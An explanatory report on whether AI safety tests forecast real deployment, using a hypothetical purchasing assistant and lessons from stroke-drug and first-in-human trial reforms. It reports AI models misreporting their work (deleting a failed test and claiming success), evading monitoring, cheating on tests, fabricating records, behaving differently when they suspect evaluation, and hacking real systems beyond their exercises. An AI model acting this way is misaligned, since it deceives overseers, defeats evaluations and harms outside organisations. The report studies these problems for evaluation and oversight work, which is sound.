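An elevenfold error matters most for faults that are rare and serious. Suppose the forecast is that the purchasing assistant will knowingly pay a false invoice once in a million orders, and the company places 50,000 orders a year. That would be one fraud every 20 years. If the forecast could be wrong by a factor of 11 in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from one fraud about every two years to one every 220 years. The company might accept the assistant at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

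In practice, the company couldn't get that forecast from replay. If it replayed 100,000 orders, it would probably see no such fraud, and by the 3/n rule this would show only that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At 50,000 orders a year, that still allows for up to about three frauds every two years.

OpenAI, which had far more data, says its method can't be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing among a million replayed ones. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, that failure would happen about ten times daily.

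As one remedy, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which serious misbehaviour seems likely, then correcting for the oversampling. If most false invoices come with a change to the supplier's bank details, and only 1% of orders include one, the company could test mainly those orders and find the fault up to a hundred times as fast. But this requires a good idea of where the fault will appear.

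Common faults are much easier to measure, and people outside the large developers can measure them too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that all the tests were converted. At a rate of 2%, replaying a few thousand tasks would be enough for a fairly good forecast.

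Replaying more old records doesn't help with new kinds of use. Suppose that last year the assistant could only recommend orders, and this year the company also lets it pay invoices. The assistant couldn't send money in any of last year's records, so cases where it now can add to the unsampled share, *d*, in the coverage bound.

Last year's suppliers were writing to a human buyer, and some will write differently once they know that an AI system reads their emails. Replay normally produces only the next reply, so it can't show how a supplier would respond to that reply, or what the assistant would do after ten more emails. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but few chatbot users have as much reason to manipulate the system as a dishonest supplier does. Williams and colleagues also warn against treating their results as evidence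 about models that gain substantially new abilities or tools.

### What a system thinks the test is for

Even a test with the right kinds of cases can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. This is a strong argument for testing with replayed conversations, since they look real to the model.

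An AI system that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. In 27% of runs on one set of alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that someone was testing its alignment, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six OpenAI models, working as agents, all made the right decision less often in safety tests than in real tasks that called for a similar decision. The decisions included what to do about a warning or a restriction halfway through a long job. People often assume the opposite, that a system will behave better if it thinks it is being tested.

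The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the test was for. To find out whether such ideas affect behaviour, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the models. Telling them that the task was a test made no significant difference. Telling them the true objective raised success rates substantially, and telling them a false one lowered success rates.

This experiment shows that a model's idea of the objective can change its score. It doesn't show that wrong ideas about the objective explain the whole gap, because the tests may also have been harder than the real tasks, and it is hard to find two situations that differ in nothing else. As a simple check, the company could run the same test three times, telling the assistant once that the test is about honesty, once that it is about saving money, and once nothing about its purpose. If the results differ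 a lot, a single score is a poor guide to how the assistant will behave when nobody mentions a test.

Some systems do behave better when they suspect a test. peralice reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative, since it comes from a single task. It also doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the line tells the model what the benchmark measures as well as that the task belongs to one.

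Fable 5.2 cheated in almost no runs of most other tasks in peralice's collection of traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. A low rate of cheating on traps may therefore be partly due to the model being good at spotting them.

In an experiment described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers took reasoning in which a model had noticed it was being tested and removed the parts about the test. The model's covert misbehaviour increased, which suggests that noticing the test had made it behave better.

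Some other systems behave worse when they are aware that a situation is artificial. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied Gemini in three sets of artificial scenarios. In one, Gemini had 15 tries to guess a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time, but it could also open the file that contained the answer. The prompt told it not to cheat, but it often did. In another scenario, a clinic needed complete patient records for an audit, but some data were missing and Gemini could invent them.

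When Gemini clearly stated in its reasoning that the scenario was artificial, it acted unethically almost as often as it did overall. Its behaviour depended on how it interpreted the scenario. It behaved better than usual when it treated the scenario as a possible safety test or trap, and worse when it treated it as a puzzle or a story in which it was playing a part. For example, when it treated the clinic's missing records as a puzzle, inventing data could seem like the solution.

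These are associations, so something else about the scenarios could have caused both the reasoning and the behaviour. But *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits.

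As the Google DeepMind researchers point out, the rate of misbehaviour in a test isn't even a minimum for the rate in use, because tests can make systems look worse than they are as well as better. Tests can also rank systems wrongly. Suppose one assistant misbehaves in 8% of real cases but only 2% of test cases, because it recognises safety tests. Another misbehaves in 4% of real cases but 20% of test cases, because it mistakes the tests for puzzles. The test would make the first look ten times as safe as the second, although it misbehaves twice as often in use.

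*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies. Developers can make tests more like real use, keep information about tests out of the training data, or suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity. Suppressing awareness can reveal a hidden fault if a model that had behaved well then misbehaves. It is less useful for a model like Gemini. If Gemini behaved better once researchers had suppressed the idea that it was solving a puzzle, this would be only weak evidence that it is safe, because altering a model's activity can have other effects.

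At a minimum, developers could report how much a model's awareness of being tested changes their results. As cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a high rate of awareness is hard to interpret on its own. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 and linked this awareness to a specific choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about whether those choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made.

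### When the simulation was real

A system can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. The filters that stop Anthropic's released models from helping with attacks were switched off, as is usual in such exercises.

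Anthropic's pre-release audits had not shown that any of its models would behave this badly. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no legitimate solution.

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. So it could recognise signs that the systems were real, but seems to have interpreted them in whatever way allowed it to continue.

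The length of the task mattered too. Researchers replayed parts of the incident and inserted a reminder that the model should act only on the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps after reading the reminder. A test that gives an instruction and checks the next action would measure the 90% rate. The lower rate is probably more relevant to a long job like purchasing.

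Mistaking reality for a simulation doesn't explain every case. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case, in which testers at Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

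Anthropic then built simulated versions of such exercises to see whether newer models would do the same. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In all of those runs, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake.

This makes the result hard to use as a forecast, because the models were right that the test was fake. Suppose a system causes harm in 30% of the situations that it believes are fake, and never otherwise. If it mistakes one real situation in a thousand for a fake one, it causes harm in 0.03% of real situations. If it mistakes one in ten, the figure is 3%. A simulated test can measure the 30%, but not how often the system mistakes real situations for fake ones.

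The company could estimate this second rate separately by showing the purchasing assistant real current orders, without letting it act on them, and counting how often it reasons as if they were an exercise. The company would also need to check that the assistant behaves well when it believes an order is real, which the calculation assumes.

Harmful behaviour was probably much more common in these exercises than it is in ordinary work. The simulated tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. But the underlying tendency also appeared outside hacking. In simulated software tasks that were impossible to complete without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did.

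### METR's judgement on Anthropic's evidence

Developers have to judge the remaining risk despite these weaknesses in their tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that their known misalignment should do little harm, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that is present across all situations. The last claim rests partly on Anthropic's own alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

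METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

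The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or block publication but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions at its request.

Their reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models improve. An assistant that can spend no more than £100 can't do a company much harm, whether or not it is honest. If the company then raises the limit to £100,000, the earlier months without a serious loss are very weak evidence of what the assistant will do with the money.

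## What did medicine change after its failures, and which changes carry over?

### Requirements for stroke drugs

After many stroke drugs had failed in patients, the Stroke Therapy Academic Industry Roundtable (STAIR) set out in 1999 what animal studies should establish before a drug is tried in people. The group said researchers should find out, in more than one species, which doses work and how late after a stroke they can be given, and should measure the animals' abilities as well as the amount of dead tissue. *Update of the stroke therapy academic industry roundtable preclinical recommendations* (2009) added randomisation, blind assessment, and sample sizes and exclusion rules fixed in advance. It also recommended testing drugs in young, healthy males first, then in females, old animals and animals with conditions such as diabetes.

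There is little evidence that the recommendations helped. According to the update, researchers had not followed the 1999 version closely, and nobody had rigorously validated it. Validation would require a drug that was developed by following the recommendations and then worked in patients, but NXY-059 failed despite full marks on a score based on them. A more recent paper, *Feasibility of a Multi-Laboratory Model of Middle Cerebral Artery Thromboembolic Stroke*, still reports that no drug meant to protect the brain has succeeded in patients.

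Some of the individual requirements do seem to matter. *Empirical evidence of bias in the design of experimental stroke studies* (Crossley, Sena and colleagues, 2008) combined 13 reviews covering 15,635 animals. Studies reported effects 13.1% larger if the person causing the stroke knew which animals would get the treatment, and 11.5% larger if the animals were otherwise healthy. Both figures have wide margins of error. Neither randomisation nor a high total quality score made a significant difference.

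The closest practice in AI is to test a system on many kinds of behaviour before release, as *Pressure Reveals Character* does with its 904 scenarios. Crossley's result is a reason to look at the separate scores instead of the total. For example, if the purchasing assistant passes nine tests out of ten but fails the one on conflicts of interest, reporting only "90% passed" would mislead readers.

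### Randomisation, blinding and reporting rules

Readers can't tell whether a study was biased if the paper leaves out how the researchers assigned and assessed the animals. The ARRIVE guidelines of 2010 therefore listed what every paper on animal experiments should report. *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) cut the minimum to ten items, including how the researchers chose the sample size and randomised the animals, who knew which animals were in which group, and which animals were excluded and why.

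More than a thousand journals endorsed the first version of the ARRIVE guidelines for reporting animal research, but the results were disappointing. Percie du Sert and colleagues cite surveys in which only 30–40% of papers reported randomisation, about 20% reported blinding and fewer than 10% justified their sample size.

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether asking for a completed checklist would improve reporting. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE into two groups, and the journal requested the checklist for only one group. No manuscript in either group complied fully. Of 38 items, only the description of the animals' housing and care improved, from 52.1% to 74.1%. Nobody had compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. By contrast, reporting improved at ten Nature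 journals that made a different checklist compulsory.

Progress also varies by field. *Behavioral assessment of neuropsychiatric outcomes in rodent stroke models* compared papers from 2003–2005 with papers from 2021–2023. The share that mentioned randomisation rose from 44% to 97%, and the share with evidence of an adequate sample size from zero to 39%. But *Preclinical pancreatic cancer mouse models for treatment with small molecule inhibitors* reviewed 297 papers and found that 34% didn't mention randomisation and only 4% described it fully. Even in the stroke papers, better reporting is only indirect evidence of better experiments, and it has not yet led to a successful drug.

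### A similar checklist for AI benchmarks

AI research has similar gaps. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They checked for what psychologists call "construct validity" and this report calls measurement validity, which is whether a score reflects what the researchers want to measure.

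| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chooses at least some test items at random | 17.1% |
| Uses statistical tests or margins of error to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

These figures are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52. The review also excludes tests that companies published without peer review, which probably include many of the alignment evaluations developers rely on.

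Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Researchers should define what they are measuring, avoid measuring anything else, choose representative tasks, and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They should also check whether systems saw the questions in training, use statistics to compare systems, analyse the errors, and explain why the test supports their claims. Specific suggestions include using several wordings of the same question and being wary of convenient sources. An exam that bans calculators, for example, uses numbers that make the sums easy, so its questions can't test how a system handles awkward numbers.

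Bean and colleagues want researchers to publish the checklist that accompanies the recommendations with their benchmarks. The PLOS ONE trial suggests that this will achieve little unless someone checks the answers. For the company, the most important row in the table is the comparison with a more realistic setting, because even a well-defined test can be a poor guide to what to buy.

### Varying the conditions on purpose

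Laboratories traditionally keep everything except the treatment the same, using mice of one strain in identical cages. This reduces random variation, but the result may apply only to those mice in those cages. Another laboratory will have different sounds, smells and staff, and its mice will have different gut bacteria, all of which can change how an animal responds to a drug.

Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues measured the problem in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (2018), using 50 studies of cooling as a treatment for stroke in rodents. On average, cooling reduced the dead tissue by 47.8%, which they treated as the true effect. They then simulated 100,000 new studies of 24 animals each from the original laboratories' reported results. A 95% margin of error should include the true effect 95% of the time. It did so only 48% of the time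 when all 24 animals came from one laboratory, 73% when they were spread over two, and 87% when they were spread over four.

Using more animals in one laboratory made matters worse, because the margin of error shrank around a figure that was specific to that laboratory. A simple formula shows why:

variance of the estimate = τ²/k + σ²/n

Here σ²/n is the ordinary sampling error with n animals, τ is the standard deviation of the effect between laboratories, and k is the number of laboratories. Adding animals reduces only σ²/n.

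The formula applies equally to AI. Suppose the assistant's agreement with the panel averages 90% across sets of instructions, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the company tests 3,000 cases with one set of instructions, sampling error is about 0.5 points and total error is about 3.0. Testing 30,000 cases with the same instructions would barely reduce the total error. Dividing the same 3,000 cases among four sets of instructions would reduce it to 1.6 points at almost no extra cost.

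Real studies with several laboratories also find smaller effects. *A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies* (Hunniford, Grudniewicz and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 of them with 100 single-laboratory studies of the same treatments and found that their effects were 0.72 standard deviations smaller. But the multi-laboratory studies also used randomisation and blinding more often, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from varying the laboratory. Voelkl's simulation has a different weakness, because it took the average of published studies as the truth, and that average is too high if most of the studies share a bias.

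The Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN) combined most of these reforms. Six laboratories tested treatments on 2,615 animals, including old mice, obese mice and rats with high blood pressure (*A multi-laboratory preclinical trial in rodents to assess treatment candidates*, 2023). A central team packaged the treatments and assigned them at random (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions*, 2026). Assessors scored 9,274 videos of the animals' behaviour without knowing which treatment each animal had received.

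SPAN dropped five of its six treatments during testing and kept only uric acid. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that uric acid showed no benefit on any of the secondary measures, and that the researchers wanted more animal studies before a clinical trial. An earlier trial of uric acid in patients had found no overall benefit. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* notes an improvement among 45 patients in that trial whose clots doctors had also removed mechanically, and mentions plans for a trial in such patients. SPAN has shown that a rigorous animal trial is feasible and can reject treatments, but it is still unknown whether the treatments it selects help patients.

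### Cautious first doses

After the TGN1412 disaster, the European Medicines Agency published guidance on first trials in people in 2007, then revised it in 2017 after a volunteer had died in a trial in Rennes, France. The revised *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) tells companies to reduce uncertainty step by step and to identify possible risks before each study. They must also justify their choice of animal. The guideline warns that close similarity in the drug's target "does not necessarily imply comparable effects". The monkeys given TGN1412 had a target closely similar to the human one, but the drug affected them differently.

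*Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers choose doses, describes the main changes for high-risk drugs. Researchers used to base the first dose on the largest amount that left animals unharmed, but should now base it on the smallest amount likely to have any biological effect. Companies should also test the drug on human tissue and use sentinel dosing, in which one volunteer receives the drug before the others. The agency's announcement, *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017), adds rules for stopping a trial and for moving to the next dose.

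Sentinel dosing would probably have limited the harm from TGN1412. Most or all of the men had received their dose before anyone fell ill, so waiting several hours after dosing the first man could have spared the other five. Such a wait would not have prevented the harm from fialuridine, which took weeks to cause liver failure.

Such disasters are rare, so it is hard to measure how much the rules have helped overall. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* describes trials in healthy volunteers as relatively safe, with mostly mild and brief harms, but adds that tragedies still happen at doses expected to have almost no effect. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts the Rennes death, which came nine years after the first guideline.

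AI developers sometimes release a system in phases for similar reasons. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.6, citing uncertainty and a large increase in capabilities. An early trial of an AI system is more informative than a drug trial in one way, because exact copies of the system tend to respond alike to the same input, whereas the next volunteer may have a different immune system. But exact copies also have the same faults.

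### Repair or replacement

Pandora Pound and Merel Ritskes-Hoitinga argued in 2018 that reforming animal experiments can solve only part of the problem. Researchers can randomise properly and use old, sick animals, but a mouse will still differ from a person in ways that nobody fully knows. On this view, animal models can never be fully valid, and the money would be better spent on methods based on human biology.

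Others would keep using animal models but combine several of them. Green gives the example of AIDS research in the 1980s and 1990s. Chimpanzees share about 99% of their protein-coding genes with people, but those infected with HIV did not develop the symptoms of AIDS. Researchers turned to macaques and cats with related viruses and to mice altered to have human-like immune responses. Each gave them partial information about the disease. Green also describes a proposal by the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks to use animal models more modestly, as a source of possible mechanisms for researchers to check in people.

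Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga are right that some difference will always remain, but a test can be useful without being fully valid. The forced swim test identified serotonin drugs even though it doesn't resemble depression. The better question is whether a human-based method predicts results in patients more accurately than the animal test it would replace, and the answer probably varies by type of harm.

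Regulators have begun to allow alternatives to animal tests. American law had required animal tests since 1938, but the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, signed in December 2022, lets companies use other methods. In April 2025 the FDA, the American drug regulator, published a roadmap for making animal tests the exception in safety studies, starting with monoclonal antibodies, the class of drug that includes TGN1412. The European Medicines Agency encourages tests on human cells where they are relevant and "sufficiently validated".

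That condition is hard to meet. Fialuridine's toxicity shows up in human liver cells, and human white blood cells react to TGN1412 under the right conditions, but researchers ran both tests after the disasters, when they knew what to look for. To validate such a test, researchers need drugs whose effects in people are known, including harmless ones, and must fix the procedure before seeing the results. A test that flagged 20 out of 20 known toxic drugs could still miss about 14% of such drugs.

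Repair is a better option for AI than for animal models, because the company can keep making its test more like real purchasing. But Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga's argument still applies to the differences that remain. No real supplier gains or loses money in even the most realistic test, and only real orders can show whether that matters.

### Assessors inside AI companies

SPAN's central team had no reason to favour any one laboratory's results. AI developers mostly test and score their own systems, so some researchers want outsiders to examine the tests. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outsiders working inside a company try to verify or disprove its safety claims and publish what they find. It argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished version comes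 too late, because a system can cause harm inside the company long before release.

OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine efforts to control them, whether OpenAI's tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning.

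Transluce will examine the alignment evaluations themselves, on terms set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can see selected evaluations, many past transcripts and the unedited reasoning of a few models. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove passages before publication. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. A broader assessment should follow in early 2027.

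Critics told NPR that this falls far short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

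The terms let an outsider compare a developer's claims with its records, which ARRIVE's checklist did not. Transluce will also report which requests OpenAI refused. But the ban on publishing results about internal models matters a good deal if the most serious risks arise before release, as Apollo argues.

### A staged plan for the purchasing assistant

The company could combine these reforms in five steps:

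1. State the tested range. The company might write: "everyday moral cases and last year's orders up to £10,000, from suppliers who thought they were writing to a person".
2. Fix the predictions, the stopping rule and the method of scoring before each stage, as OpenAI did with some of its forecasts from replayed conversations.
3. Include pairs of cases in which wording and meaning come apart. A "confidential rebate" paid to the company is acceptable, but a "loyalty bonus" paid to the buyer is a kickback. An assistant that goes by suspicious words will get both wrong.
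4. Widen the assistant's authority in stages.
5. Compare the results with the predictions, using an auditor who did not build the assistant, and go on only if they match.

The stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Most it can pay on one order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend what to do with live orders, while a buyer decides independently | £0 |
| 2 | Place orders with existing suppliers | £100 |
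| 3 | Also choose new suppliers | £1,000 |
| 4 | Also negotiate prices | £10,000 |

Suppose the company moves on after 3,000 orders without a serious error, and goes back a stage if there is one. If the true rate of serious errors is one in a thousand, the company has a 95% chance of seeing at least one in those 3,000 orders, but if the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is only 26%. Small limits reduce the losses from errors the company misses. At one serious error per thousand orders, it would lose at most 10p per order on average in stage 2, but up to £10 in stage 4.

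Minor errors are also useful, because they are common enough to test a prediction. Suppose the company expects the assistant to query 20 to 40 correct invoices in every thousand, and it queries only two. Even though this is better than predicted, the company has reason to find out why before raising the limit, because the assistant may have stopped checking invoices properly.

### Where the plan fails

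Each stage is a distribution shift. A supplier has little reason to bribe anyone over a £100 order, so 3,000 small orders handled honestly are weak evidence about a £10,000 contract. The company therefore needs new predictions and tests at every stage, just as a higher dose of a drug needs testing even when a lower one was safe. If the developer updates the model, or the company gives it a new tool, some of the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

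Some errors also take time to discover. At 50,000 orders a year, the assistant handles about 4,000 a month. If the auditor needs a month to discover a false invoice, the company could finish a stage and raise the limit before learning of the first one. The company has to wait longer between stages than it takes to find an error. For some frauds that could mean waiting a year, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to skip the wait.

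The plan works worst when the first serious error is irreversible, because its stopping rule takes effect only after that error. This is tolerable when the error costs £100. But if the assistant sends one supplier's confidential bid to a rival, nobody can take the information back, and if it buys an unsuitable safety valve, someone could die. Spending limits don't help much here, because a cheap valve can be as dangerous as an expensive one. Medicine can limit the harm from a first trial by starting with a tiny dose, but the company can't reduce the harm from a leaked bid in the same way.

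For actions like these, the company would have to require approval from a buyer with enough time to check each one, or not give the assistant the means to take them. Withholding rival bids, for example, would prevent the assistant from leaking them but also from comparing them, which may be much of the reason for having it.
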